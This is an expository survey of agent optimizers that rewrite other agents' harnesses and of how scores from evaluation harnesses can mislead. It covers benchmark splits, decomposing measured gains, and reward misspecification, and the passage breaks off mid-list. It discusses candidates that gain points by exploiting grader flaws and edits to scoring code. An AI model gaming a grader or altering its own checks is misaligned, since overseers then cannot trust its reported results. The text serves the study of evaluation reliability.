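# Agent Optimizers and Evaluation Harnesses: Reward Misspecification, Grader Gaming and Infrastructure Variance

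## How an agent optimizer edits, runs and scores another agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to ordinary code that lets the model act. The code sends the model its instructions, runs the commands the model outputs, saves notes between steps and determines when to stop. An agent optimizer is a program that improves an agent by rewriting this code while the model stays the same. It edits the agent, runs the new version on a set of tasks, reads the score and edits again. Engineers still do much of this work by hand, but the optimizer is now usually a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading and editing files and running programs.

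*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) prints the log of one such run. The agent being improved was Terminus-KIRA, an open-source agent that works in a computer terminal, and its tasks came from Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 difficult command-line jobs. The starting version scored 64.4%. The optimizer read the records of failed attempts and found that fragments of an end-of-command marker were leaking into the model's input, which seemed to cause endless loops. In a single edit, it added code to strip the fragments and break the loops, and rewrote the prompt to make the agent clean up after itself. The score fell to 58.9%. A second candidate kept those changes, altered how the agent confirms that it has finished, and scored 57.8%.

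Before its third attempt, the optimizer compared the two failed attempts. Both used the new prompt, and it concluded that the cleanup instructions were making the agent delete things it still needed. It restored the old prompt, kept the bug fixes and got 63.3%. Three more edits also scored below the starting version. The seventh kept the existing logic and added a single shell command that runs before the model's first turn and puts a list of the machine's files, programming languages and tools into the prompt. That candidate scored best, and the optimizer built its next edit on it.

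This may well be good debugging, but the four percentages are all multiples of 1/90, so the third candidate probably fell short of the starting agent by only one attempt.

### The parts and their names

Most of the terms here come from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. The *agent harness* is the code around the model, including prompts, tools, control flow, memory and retry rules. The model and agent harness make up the *target agent*, which the optimizer is trying to improve, and a score always measures the two together. Each version the optimizer saves is a *candidate*.

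The *evaluation harness* is separate software that runs the target agent on the tasks, records every step, applies the grader and adds up the results. The *grader* turns a finished attempt into a score. It may be a set of unit tests, a comparison with a stored answer, or a second language model that scores the work against a rubric. The score depends heavily on what the grader checks. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end with a message that the flight is booked, but the outcome that counts is whether the reservation exists in the database.

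The literature calls nearly all of these things "the harness". *VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the target agent's code and calls its own evaluation system an "outer harness". Lee and colleagues also call their search system a harness, "in the broad sense". *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from Scale AI, the company behind VeRO, adds "coding harness" for the code around the optimizer's own model. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) uses the word for both the code that guides the model and the code that evaluates it, and studies repairs to the evaluation code. So "the system improved its harness" can mean that the agent got better at its job, or that something changed the code that scores it.

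*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses a component's function to determine whether candidates may change it. Candidates may revise any critics and provisional checks inside the agent, but not the final assessment, which includes the scoring, the verification of outcomes and the records that determine the result.

### The problem VeRO poses

Ursekar and colleagues give the loop a formal statement. A task has a space of inputs, a space of outputs and an evaluation function that assigns each output a number between 0 and 1. An output includes the whole trace of the attempt as well as the final answer, so the grader may score either. A target agent A is a program that takes an input x and produces an output A(x). The optimizer should find

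The goal is to find the agent A in 𝒜ᵣ that maximizes E[ score of A(x) ], with x drawn from the held-out test tasks, subject to n ≤ B.

The expectation E averages over tasks and over chance, since a language model, whether in the agent or the grader, can respond differently to the same input. The set 𝒜ᵣ contains only the programs that the rules allow. The rules specify which models the agent may call, which outside services it may use and which files the optimizer may write. Without them, the easiest way to raise the score would be to swap in a stronger model. The number of evaluations is n, and the evaluation budget is B.

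The budget exists because running agents costs money. In VeRO's main experiments, one evaluation is a full pass over a development or validation set of 46 to 100 tasks, so a budget of B = 8 means about 400 to 800 agent runs. On Terminal-Bench 2, where one full pass with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 costs about $180, Ursekar and colleagues counted single tasks instead. B excludes the optimizer's own inference. That inference cost only about $3 or less per run on Terminal-Bench, but they list its exclusion as a limitation because two optimizers with the same n can differ a lot in total computation. The year before VeRO, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) posed a very similar problem for systems built from language-model calls, with B counting individual runs.

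Nobody can compute the best agent in 𝒜ᵣ, so in *HarnessOpt-Bench* Ursekar and colleagues substitute the practical goal of maximizing the *lift*, which is the new agent's average score minus the starting agent's. They define this average over the *training* tasks, which the optimizer has seen, although the formal goal concerns tasks it has not seen. They write that "the optimizer never observes the quantity it maximizes".

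VeRO's Algorithm 1 sets out a typical run:

1. The optimizer looks at sample tasks, at the traces of earlier evaluations and at the target agent's current code.
2. Its language model proposes an edit.
3. The optimizer writes the edit to the agent's files, and VeRO saves a snapshot in Git, a version-control program.
4. The optimizer requests an evaluation. VeRO runs the new version, stores its traces and scores, and adds one to n.
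5. If the new score is lower than the previous one, the optimizer may restore the previous version.
6. When n reaches B, the loop stops and returns the version with the highest score of all those tried.

VeRO does not impose this order. The optimizer may study ten traces before an edit or none, and the rollback in step 5 is optional. Step 5 compares only two scores, so luck alone can cause or prevent a rollback. In step 6, the optimizer returns the version with the highest score, regardless of its earlier reasoning.

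### What the optimizer sees

Between the stored history and the optimizer stands what Ursekar and colleagues call the *observation interface*, written f. Each new agent comes from the rule

> Aₜ₊₁ = S( f(all earlier agents and their traces), C ),

where S is the optimizer and C is any extra guidance, such as a description of the task or a list of common pitfalls. The function f settles which old versions the optimizer can open, whether it gets full logs or summary statistics, whether it sees results for single tasks or only an average, and which tools it must use to get at them. Two optimizers that work through different interfaces are solving different problems, and for that reason VeRO holds f constant when it compares them.

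Lee and colleagues tested how much the interface matters by restricting what the optimizer could see. On a text-classification problem, an optimizer that saw only the code and scores of earlier candidates produced candidates with a median accuracy of 34.6%. Adding summaries written by a language model raised the median only to 34.9%. With the full execution traces, the median was 50.0%, higher than the accuracy of the best candidate from either restricted condition. These accuracies were measured on the tasks used during the search, so they are better evidence of how well the optimizer improved its search score than of how its candidates would perform on held-out tasks. In the Terminal-Bench run described above, the optimizer read heavily, opening a median of 82 files per iteration, about 40% of them execution traces.

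In the 180 main runs of *HarnessOpt-Bench*, however, the optimizers asked for full traces only 21 times, and those that spent more of their actions reading evaluation output tended to gain less. The optimizers chose what to read, so this correlation might arise because weak optimizers both read more and achieve less. Ursekar and colleagues suggest that short per-task summaries may already be enough to locate the failures. Lee and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of what happens when the information is missing altogether, though it covers only one kind of task.

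### Three sets of tasks

An optimizer that studies a task closely can write code that works only on that task. The usual defence is to divide the tasks into three sets, with a rule for what the optimizer can see of each. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the optimizer sees the inputs, the result of each task and the traces on the *development set*, and uses them to find out what goes wrong. On the *validation set* it sees only a total score, which it uses to choose among candidates. The *test set* stays hidden until the optimizer has nominated a final candidate, and the evaluation server then scores that candidate on it. A *held-out score* is a score on tasks that were not used to edit or choose candidates.

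In one example run in *HarnessOpt-Bench*, the language model Claude Opus 5 worked on improving an agent that answers questions from a collection of documents. It tried the starting agent and its first candidate on part of the development set, then tested further candidates there. It sent the promising ones to validation and submitted the one with the best validation score. Judging by their labels, its last three edits only raised the number of parallel attempts at each question, from three to four, then five, then six.

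Experiments often lack one of the sets. The table gives the number of tasks in each set for three of VeRO's benchmarks, MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and GAIA (multi-step questions for a general assistant), and for two treatments of Terminal-Bench 2.

| Experiment | Development | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ursekar and colleagues, *VeRO*: MATH | 59 | 60 | 486 |
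| Ursekar and colleagues, *VeRO*: GPQA | 98 | none | 100 |
| Ursekar and colleagues, *VeRO*: GAIA | 50 | 87 | none |
| Lee and colleagues: Terminal-Bench 2 | 89 | the same 89 | the same 89 |
| Ursekar and colleagues, *HarnessOpt-Bench*: Terminal-Bench 2 | 17 | 36 | 36 |

VeRO uses the same 87 GAIA tasks to choose its winning agent and to report that agent's score, because GAIA's publishers keep the official test set private and dividing the public part further would have left very small sets. For GPQA, VeRO chooses the agent using the development tasks, and Ursekar and colleagues acknowledge the risk of overfitting. Lee and colleagues argue that Terminal-Bench 2 is too small and too expensive to divide without weakening the search, and that repeated tuning on the full benchmark is standard practice there. As a partial check, they looked for task-specific text in the resulting agents. *HarnessOpt-Bench*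 later divided the same 89 tasks, leaving a test set in which each task is worth almost three percentage points.

### From prompt tuning to whole programs

The main change in this loop over time has been how much of the agent the optimizer may rewrite. Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues (2023), in *DSPy*, built a compiler that takes a chain of language-model calls, a few training examples and a metric, and searches for worked examples that raise the metric when added to the prompts. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, had a language model criticize a result in writing and passed the criticism back through the chain to revise each prompt, by analogy with the gradients that train neural networks. Agrawal and colleagues combined such written reflection with an evolutionary search over prompts. Meanwhile, other researchers let the optimizer write the agent's code. In *Automated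 Design of Agentic Systems* (2024), usually called ADAS, a "meta agent" programs new agents, scores them on validation data and adds them to an archive that informs the next design. *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes ADAS and two similar systems as the same cycle of sampling, evaluating and repeating. AFlow ran a tree search over workflows written as code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine had agents modify their own programs. VeRO and *Meta-Harness*, both from 2026, gave a general coding agent the target agent's whole program and its past results. Lee and colleagues, who built Meta-Harness, think this became practical only around early 2026, when coding agents improved sharply. Meta-Harness still runs a fixed outer loop and asks the coding agent for new candidates at each turn, while VeRO leaves the whole search to the coding agent.

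### What a rise in the score is made of

Wei and colleagues use "self-evolution" for the process of updating and reserve "self-improvement" for a gain that a comparison has established. The distinction is relevant to all of these systems, because people can easily take a higher score to mean that the agent is better.

In one of VeRO's Terminal-Bench runs, the optimizer found that the target agent crashed whenever its model produced a malformed tool call, which had happened on 11 of the 89 tasks. The optimizer added checks, cut the amount of command output shown to the model and lengthened the prompt. The crashes stopped, but only three of those 11 tasks then passed. Over the whole benchmark, the agent went from 27 passes to 30. It solved ten new tasks but failed seven it had solved before, so it is hard to tell from the net gain of three whether the agent improved overall.

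It helps to write down everything that can move the number. The identity below is bookkeeping devised for this purpose, not a result from any of the papers:

> measured gain = real gain + change in grader error + effect of changed computing conditions + sampling error

The measured gain is the final candidate's score minus the starting agent's, as the loop reports it. To make the other terms exact, give the starting agent the subscript 0 and the final candidate the subscript 1. Let q be the rate at which an agent truly does the work well on the kind of task that matters, under the computing conditions in force when the starting agent was scored. Let g be the average score that the grader would give under those same conditions if tasks and attempts were unlimited. Let g′ be that average under the conditions in force when the final candidate ran, and let s be the score on record. Then:

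- real gain = q₁ − q₀
- change in grader error = (g₁ − q₁) − (g₀ − q₀)
- effect of changed computing conditions = g′₁ − g₁
- sampling error = (s₁ − g′₁) − (s₀ − g₀)

The four lines add up to s₁ − s₀, the measured gain, because all the other terms cancel. The grader term covers both a scoring rule that rewards the wrong thing and an agent that exploits the grader. The computing term covers memory, time limits, machine load and network access.

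Here is a case with invented numbers, in percentage points. An optimizer reports that an agent has gone from 50 to 62.

| | Starting agent | Final candidate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 46 | 51 | +5 |
| Grader error | +4 | +7 | +3 |
| Changed computing conditions | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Sampling error | 0 | +2 | +2 |
| Reported score | 50 | 62 | +12 |

The agent improved by 5 points, but the loop shows only the 12-point total in the bottom row. Running both agents again on identical machines would remove the computing term, and a large set of fresh tasks would shrink the sampling term. Neither would reduce the 3 points from grader errors, because the grader would make the same mistakes on the new tasks.

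For a candidate fixed in advance, sampling error is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, and it averages to zero over many repetitions. This is no longer true after step 6 of Algorithm 1 selects a candidate by its score. Among several candidates of equal quality, the one with the highest score had the most luck, so selection biases the sampling term upward. Edits that fit the peculiarities of the scored tasks also bias it upward.

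The terms can interact, and then the split between them depends on the starting point. Suppose an edit makes the agent run four attempts in parallel, which needs more memory than the original machine has. On that machine the attempts crash and the edit gains nothing, but on a larger machine it gains 8 points. The identity as written attributes all 8 points to computing conditions, while the same calculation starting from the larger machine would count them as real gain. Both calculations are correct, because the improvement needs both the edit and the memory. Selection interacts with the grader in a similar way. The optimizer keeps the candidate with the highest total, so when the grader has a flaw, a candidate that gains points by exploiting it has the same advantage as one that does better work.

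## What optimizers change and how much they gain

The reported gains from agent optimizers are measured gains, so each one mixes the four terms above in unknown proportions. They range from slightly below zero to more than 40 percentage points. Much of that spread comes from the choice of tasks and how well the agent performed before optimization.

In VeRO's main study, Ursekar and colleagues ran eight optimizer configurations on five tasks, three times each, for 120 runs. Each run allowed up to eight evaluations, and the target agent always used GPT-4.1 mini. Seven configurations were coding agents with different models, tools and permissions, and the eighth was GEPA, the evolutionary prompt search. The starting agents averaged 0.50 over the five tasks. The best configuration, a small coding agent that the VeRO team wrote and ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5, raised the average to 0.61. The others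 raised it to between 0.52 and 0.59.

| Task | Starting agent | Best configuration | Same optimizer, limited to prompts, tool descriptions and parameters | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| TAU-Bench Retail | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| SimpleQA | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| GPQA | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| MATH | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

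Nearly all of the rise comes from the first three rows, where the agent has to use tools: GAIA's multi-step questions, TAU-Bench Retail's customer requests, and SimpleQA's factual questions. The GAIA agent started with no tools, which left an easy improvement for any optimizer that could write code. GEPA could not add tools but still reached 0.21, so part of the rise on GAIA came from wording.

Scores on GPQA and MATH barely changed. To test whether the optimizers had run out of evaluations, Ursekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with budgets from 2 to 32 evaluations. GPQA scores stayed between 0.600 and 0.630 and MATH scores between 0.890 and 0.897, and they concluded that the target model was the limit. That is plausible for MATH, where the agent solved 87% of the problems before any edit. The conclusion is less secure for GPQA, because the experiment rules out a shortage of evaluations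 but not the possibility that the optimizers never tried an edit that would have helped.

Optimizers can improve results on reasoning tasks when the new code brings in outside information. Lee and colleagues used Meta-Harness to write a program that looks up similar problems in a collection of more than 500,000 solved ones. Accuracy on 200 olympiad-level problems, averaged over five models, rose from 34.1% to 38.8%. But an ordinary keyword search over the same collection already reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from having the collection.

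The budget experiment also gives a rough idea of how reproducible VeRO's scores are. With the same optimizer and eight evaluations, the GAIA score was 0.195, compared with 0.26 in the main study. On TAU-Bench Retail, the score rose with each increase in budget but reached only 0.528 at 32 evaluations, below the main study's 0.55 at eight. Each number comes from three runs, so differences of several points between configurations are hard to interpret.

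### A better starting agent gains less

The same group published *HarnessOpt-Bench* in August 2026 to compare language models as optimizers. Ursekar and colleagues tested Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, each in three coding harnesses (the code around the optimizer's own model). All five models used the same two harnesses, plus one made by the model's developer. They ran each combination of model and harness three times on each of four tasks, for a total of 180 core runs. The tasks were Terminal-Bench, GAIA, OfficeQA (questions about a collection of documents) and BrowseComp-Plus (research in a fixed set of web documents).

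Ten points are easier to win from a score of 20% than from 85%, so they report *normalized gain*:

> g = (final score − starting score) / (1 − starting score)

Both scores come from the hidden test set. A g of 1 means the final agent solves everything, 0 means no change, and a negative value means the optimizer made the agent worse. On OfficeQA, for example, the starting agent scored 0.341, and Claude Opus 5 with one of the shared coding harnesses averaged g = 0.67. This is two thirds of the way from the starting score to a perfect one, or a final score of about 0.78. The average g over all 15 combinations of model and coding harness was 0.47 on OfficeQA, 0.31 on GAIA, 0.30 on BrowseComp-Plus and 0.13 on Terminal-Bench.

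The starting agents in these runs were deliberately crude, and the one for GAIA was a stub that answered no questions. The researchers therefore repeated the GAIA and Terminal-Bench experiments from three starting agents per benchmark, with 45 runs per starting agent. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Starting score | Mean normalized gain | Implied mean final score |
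|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Stub | 0.000 | +0.310 | 0.31 |
| GAIA | OpenCode, an open-source coding agent | 0.475 | +0.163 | 0.56 |
| GAIA | Working research agent | 0.596 | +0.023 | 0.61 |
| Terminal-Bench | Stub | 0.000 | +0.309 | 0.31 |
| Terminal-Bench | Simple command loop | 0.241 | +0.132 | 0.34 |
| Terminal-Bench | OpenCode | 0.380 | +0.019 | 0.39 |

The normalized gain shrinks almost to nothing for a good starting agent, even though normalization already accounts for its smaller room to improve. In percentage points, the gains in the three GAIA rows are about 31, 9 and 1. GPT-5.6 Terra, the weakest of the five optimizers, made the working research agent worse on average. The choice of starting agent also mattered more than the optimization. Runs that began from the GAIA stub ended at 0.31 on average, well below OpenCode's score before any edits.

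One reason for the decline is that mature agents have few obvious faults left to fix. But in the last Terminal-Bench row, the optimizers gained very little even though the target model could have scored much higher. That copy of OpenCode reached the model through a slow generic connection and timed out on 45 of 111 attempts. The stock version timed out on 9 and scored 0.607 with the same model. It is unclear whether any permitted edit could have fixed the slowness.

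VeRO includes an earlier comparison of this kind, in which the simpler agent gained more on the benchmark used for optimization but was also more likely to get worse on other tasks. Ursekar and colleagues built a minimal agent, Pawn, and a more sophisticated one, Knight, on the same model, and had a coding agent optimize each of them 16 times on GAIA's training tasks. They report that the best runs gained 11.5 points for Pawn and 6.9 for Knight on held-out GAIA tasks, and conclude that simpler agents leave more room for improvement. Averaging their results over all runs, which better reflects a typical run, gives 5.7 points for Pawn and 2.7 for Knight, which agrees with their conclusion. On FACTS, a set of 890 questions not used in the optimization, Pawn gained only 0.5 points on average and Knight gained 2.7. Half of Pawn's runs lowered its FACTS score, while Knight's score rose in all 15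 of its completed evaluations. In one Pawn run, the optimizer added an elaborate verification tool that raised the GAIA score by almost 6 points but lowered the SimpleQA score by 18.

A weak agent harness limits an agent differently than a weak model does. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) optimized agent harnesses for three small language models on seven routine business tasks and found significant gains on 16 of the 21 pairs of task and model. The more capable small models gained 48.8%, compared with 15.5% for the less capable ones. Clear instructions and better tools seem to help most when the model is good enough to use them and doesn't already have them.

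### What the optimizers edit

Optimizers mostly edit prompts. In VeRO, Ursekar and colleagues used a language model to label the changes that optimizers made between evaluations. After the first round, the coding agents acting as optimizers attempted prompt changes more than half the time, and their edits became less varied as the runs went on. The researchers suggest that optimizers return to prompts when more ambitious changes fail to raise the score. Yang and colleagues found a similar preference in their study, where 86% of the successful adaptations added instructions or other context and 43% created a new tool.

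One edit can combine these categories. In one of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a small model had to process a company's equipment requests and keep every department within its budget. The optimizer wrote out a fixed plan, removed tools the task did not need, and added a check that stops the model from sending the same message twice. Accuracy rose from 75.0% to 98.3%, slightly above the 97.3% that a much larger model scored with the ordinary agent harness.

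Some failures cannot be fixed by changing the prompt. One BrowseComp-Plus question in *HarnessOpt-Bench* asks for the title of a 1980s television episode about the arrest of a smuggler with diplomatic immunity. The starting agent's search tool returned only the first 512 words of each document, and the title was deep inside a fan blog that opened with a different subject. The blog appeared in the search results at least 25 times in each of three attempts, but the agent never opened it and guessed wrongly every time. Claude Opus 5, as the optimizer, changed the search tool so that each result also included the passage that best matched the query, and the new agent answered correctly in all three attempts. The same edit rewrote the prompt and added other features, and Ursekar and colleagues did not test these changes separately. But in the recorded runs, the first search returned the missing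 passage, so it is fairly clear that the search change fixed this failure.

They also asked whether optimizers that edit more widely gain more. They listed eight parts of the agent harness:

- the prompt
- context management
- the limit on steps
- retry and timeout rules
- tool definitions
- answer extraction
- retrieval
- reasoning effort

For each combination of model and coding harness, they then compared the share of the eight that the optimizer changed with its gain. The rank correlation ranged from 0.40 to 0.80 across tasks. The number of lines changed correlated slightly more strongly with gain, at 0.50 to 0.88. The negative correlation with reading evaluation output, mentioned earlier, ranged from −0.42 to −0.75.

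This evidence is too weak to support advice to edit everything, because it compares whole configurations. Claude Opus 5, which gained most overall, also edited nearly every part on most tasks, but a strong optimizer might edit widely and gain more without the wider editing causing the gain. Wider editing also didn't always accompany larger gains. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 0.38 with one coding harness while editing on average only one of the eight parts, but gained 0.11 with its developer's own coding harness while editing about five. The count of edited parts also includes edits that the optimizer later discarded.

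On OfficeQA, Terminal-Bench and GAIA, final candidates with larger gains tended to use more tokens per attempt, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.82. BrowseComp-Plus showed no such relation. An edit that makes an agent try each question six times instead of three may be a real improvement, but the buyer pays for the extra tokens at every use.

Meta-Harness and *Agentic Harness Engineering* both let the optimizer change more of the agent harness and see more of the evidence, in different ways. In Meta-Harness, the agent harness is a single Python program that the optimizer may rewrite completely, and the evidence is a directory with the code, scores and raw traces of every earlier candidate. Lee and colleagues report 76.4% on Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Opus 4.6, against 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, the stronger of the two agents from which the search began. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5,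 the scores were 37.6% and 33.7%. The benchmark has 89 tasks, so these gains amount to roughly one and a half and three and a half tasks, and the search had used the same 89. Their text-classification result has a separate test set and a larger gain, 48.6% against 40.9% for the best hand-designed method. Accuracy rose by 16 points on predicting criminal charges and 9 on diagnosing diseases, but fell by 2 on a chemistry problem.

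*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu et al., 2026) divides the agent harness into seven kinds of file: system prompt, tool descriptions, tool code, middleware (code that runs between the model's steps), skills, sub-agent settings and long-term memory. A second agent reads the traces and writes a report on each task and an overall summary, and the optimizer can check their claims against the original traces. With every edit, the optimizer must record which tasks it expects to fix and which it may break. The next round tests these predictions, and the system reverses edits that fail. In one ten-round campaign, the score on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%, again with the same 89 tasks used for searching and scoring. Transferred to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 repairs to real software, the finished agent scored 75.6% against the starting agent's 75.2%, a difference of two tasks,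 but used 12% fewer tokens.

Lin and colleagues then added components of the finished agent to the starting agent one at a time. Memory alone added 5.6 points, tools 3.3 and middleware 2.2, while the new system prompt alone lowered the score by 2.3. That loss is two tasks out of 89 and could be chance, but the lack of any gain is consistent with VeRO, where optimizers that could change only prompts and parameters stopped at 0.54. The three gains add up to 11.1 points, more than the 7.3 gained by the whole agent. According to Lin and colleagues, several components make the agent recheck its work before finishing, and together they waste time on long tasks.

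### Special tools, guidance and larger budgets

If most edits are ordinary programming, an ordinary coding agent may need little help to make them. *AGL-SKILL* (Tsui, Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested this in November by giving off-the-shelf coding agents a target agent, some labelled training examples and a budget of $5, $10 or $25 to cover both the optimizer's and the target's model calls. The optimizers were Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in two other coding harnesses, and the target model was GPT-5.4 mini. The paper compared them with published methods that optimize a *skill*, a folder of instructions, scripts and reference material that an agent can load. One of these, SkillOpt, had the best or joint-best published score on all five benchmarks.

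| Benchmark | Starting agent | Unguided coding agents | SkillOpt, as published |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing Excel files) | 0.277 | 0.694 | 0.475 |
| OfficeQA | 0.322 | 0.539 | 0.488 |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | 0.578 | 0.998 | 0.858 |
| SearchQA (questions on web snippets) | 0.764 | 0.824 | 0.802 |
| LiveMath (multiple-choice mathematics) | 0.261 | 0.649 | 0.328 |

The average lead over SkillOpt is 0.15. About three fifths of it comes from ALFWorld and LiveMath, where many of the final agents score well because they no longer call the language model for some or all of the tasks. The lead is also large on SpreadsheetBench, where most runs made the same ordinary edit, which has the agent repair a generated script that fails and try again. On OfficeQA and SearchQA the lead is only 0.05 and 0.02. SkillOpt edits only a skill document, while these coding agents could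 change tools and any other code, so the table compares methods that search different spaces.

Guidance did not raise the optimizers' average score. Tsui and colleagues wrote a skill for optimizing agents, with advice on tracking the budget and reading failures. They also tried versions of it that required two parallel sub-agents or separate copies of the code for competing ideas, and a two-phase procedure that first raises the score and then cuts the cost. Across the five benchmarks, the unguided optimizers averaged 0.74, and the four guided versions averaged between 0.68 and 0.74. A larger budget also made little difference. The $25 runs beat the $5 runs in two thirds of the comparisons, by 0.03 on average, and a quarter of the optimizers given $25 stopped with more than a fifth of it left.

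This conflicts with part of VeRO's account. Ursekar and colleagues compared plain Claude Code, which averaged 0.53, with the best configuration, which averaged 0.61, and took the difference as evidence that VeRO's infrastructure is necessary for optimizing agents. Tsui and colleagues object that this comparison also changes the optimizer. When Claude Code received VeRO's evaluation tools and library of design patterns, its average rose by only about 0.02, to 0.55. The rest of the difference appeared when VeRO's own coding agent replaced Claude Code. The objection is sound, and even the 0.02 gain is uncertain, since GPQA rose by 0.06 with the tools and TAU-Bench Retail fell by 0.04. The objection does not apply to the infrastructure's other purpose, which is to enforce the budget and keep the test tasks hidden.

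The two groups also differ on instructions. In VeRO, Pawn did best on average when the optimizer had a long guide with design patterns, and Knight did best when it had a short guide without them. Each average covers only four runs per agent, so the pattern may not hold. Alternatively, the need for guidance may have faded as models improved. VeRO's optimizers ran on models from 2025. In *HarnessOpt-Bench*, Ursekar and colleagues tested successive Claude and GPT releases from November 2025 to July 2026, and the later ones were generally better optimizers.

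### Three Terminal-Bench runs, task by task

Average scores don't show how many individual tasks an optimizer wins and loses. VeRO's case study on Terminal-Bench 2 gives the outcome of every task for three runs. The target agent was Terminus-KIRA with Claude Haiku 4.5, and the optimizer was Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. In two runs, one with a budget of 89 task attempts and one with 178, the optimizer looked up earlier results through VeRO's query tools. In the third, it had 178 attempts and read the same evidence as files.

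| Outcome on the 89 tasks | Starting agent | Query tools, 89 attempts | Files, 178 attempts | Query tools, 178 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 27 | 30 | 27 | 33 |
| Finished but failed | 21 | 27 | 35 | 26 |
| Crashed or timed out | 41 | 32 | 27 | 30 |
| Newly passed | | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| Passed before, now failed | | 7 | 6 | 6 |

The run with files began and ended at 27 passes, having gained six and lost six. The optimizer still stopped all 11 crashes from malformed tool calls, as did the optimizer in the 89-attempt run described earlier. It also cut failures caused by overlong input from 13 to 1, added a warning for when the agent repeats itself, and expanded the prompt from 8 lines to 23. During the search, one candidate passed 9 of 20 sampled tasks (45%), which looked like a clear improvement on the starting agent's 30%.

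But of the 11 tasks that had crashed, only one passed, compared with three in the run with 89 attempts. Most of the others got further but still failed, either by producing a wrong result or by running out of time. In the run with files, agent timeouts rose from 16 to 23. A crash ends a task before later problems can appear, so the number of crashes an edit removes is a poor guide to how many more tasks will pass.

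The best of the three runs did not fix those 11 crashes. Its optimizer shortened the prompt and the tool descriptions and reduced how much command output the model saw, which cut overlong-input failures from 13 to 2. The run gained twelve tasks and lost six.

The starting agent passed three tasks that all three optimized agents failed. Ursekar and colleagues attribute this to the changes in prompts and output length, and all three optimizers had cut the output limit from 30 kilobytes to between 15 and 20. The starting agent may instead have passed by chance on its one recorded attempt at tasks it usually fails, in which case later agents would usually fail them too, regardless of the code changes. Each setting ran only once, so the data cannot show which explanation is correct. For the same reason, Ursekar and colleagues do not attribute the higher pass rates to the query tools.

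In *Agentic Harness Engineering*, the optimizer had to predict which tasks its edits would fix or break. Lin and colleagues found that it named 51% of the tasks that then began to pass, compared with 11% for random guessing. It named only 11% of the tasks that then began to fail, compared with 5% for guessing. An optimizer that could better predict which tasks its edits would break might avoid breaking them.

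## Reward misspecification: when the score rewards the wrong thing

Counting the tasks that start or stop passing after an edit is useful only if a pass from the grader means the agent did the work well. *Reward misspecification* is a mismatch between what the grader rewards and what its designers want.

The symbols introduced earlier make this exact, with q(a) for candidate a's true success rate and g(a) for its long-run average score from the grader. A grader is misspecified for a set of candidates if the set contains two, a and b, such that

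> g(a) > g(b), but q(a) < q(b).

An optimizer choosing between these two will keep the worse one, even with perfect measurements. Skalse, Howe and colleagues introduced this test for reinforcement learning in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). They call two reward functions *hackable* over a set of *policies* (rules for choosing actions) if the functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders.

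Picking the best candidate depends only on the order of the scores. A grader that adds four points to every candidate's score reports the wrong success rate but still picks the right candidate, as Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to the owner. Suppose the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. It never ranks a worse result higher, because the higher-ranked result has at least one more counted room clean, and the kitchen it leaves out is worth no more than that room. If the reward counts only the attic, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

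Even the reward that counts two rooms fails if the robot can act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only on half of all days, earns 0.5 under that reward and is worth 0.5 to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen earns 0 and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if every randomized policy is available, two reward functions that never conflict must rank all policies identically, unless one function gives every policy the same score. Language-model agents also behave randomly, often passing a task on one attempt and failing it on the next, so a grader that leaves out something important will usually put some pair of agents in the wrong order.

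For a finite set of policies, however, there is always some reward function that differs from the true one, is not constant and never conflicts with it. An optimizer can write only finitely many programs of a given length, so an imperfect grader can be safe in principle. But the theorem doesn't provide a way to tell whether a particular test suite is safe.

A misordered pair may also never matter, because the optimizer may never encounter it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict for this reason, noting that a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a looser definition by Laidlaw and colleagues, in which a proxy reward that correlates with the true reward under the starting policy is hackable if the policy that maximizes the proxy earns less true reward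 than the starting policy. A grader that leads an optimizer to a real gain of 2 points when 10 were available is acceptable under this definition but not under the stricter one.

### Random error and gaming are different problems

If a grader makes random errors, sometimes failing good work and sometimes passing bad work, equally for all candidates and independently on each run, more runs will bring the candidates into the right order. More runs don't correct misspecification, because g is already an average over all runs.

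Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which a measure can fail once people optimize it:

- *Regressional*: the measure equals the goal plus noise, so the cases that measure highest tend to have favourable noise.
- *Extremal*: selection moves into a region where the usual relation between measure and goal breaks down.
- *Causal*: someone changes the measure without changing the goal, like a teacher who alters the grades.
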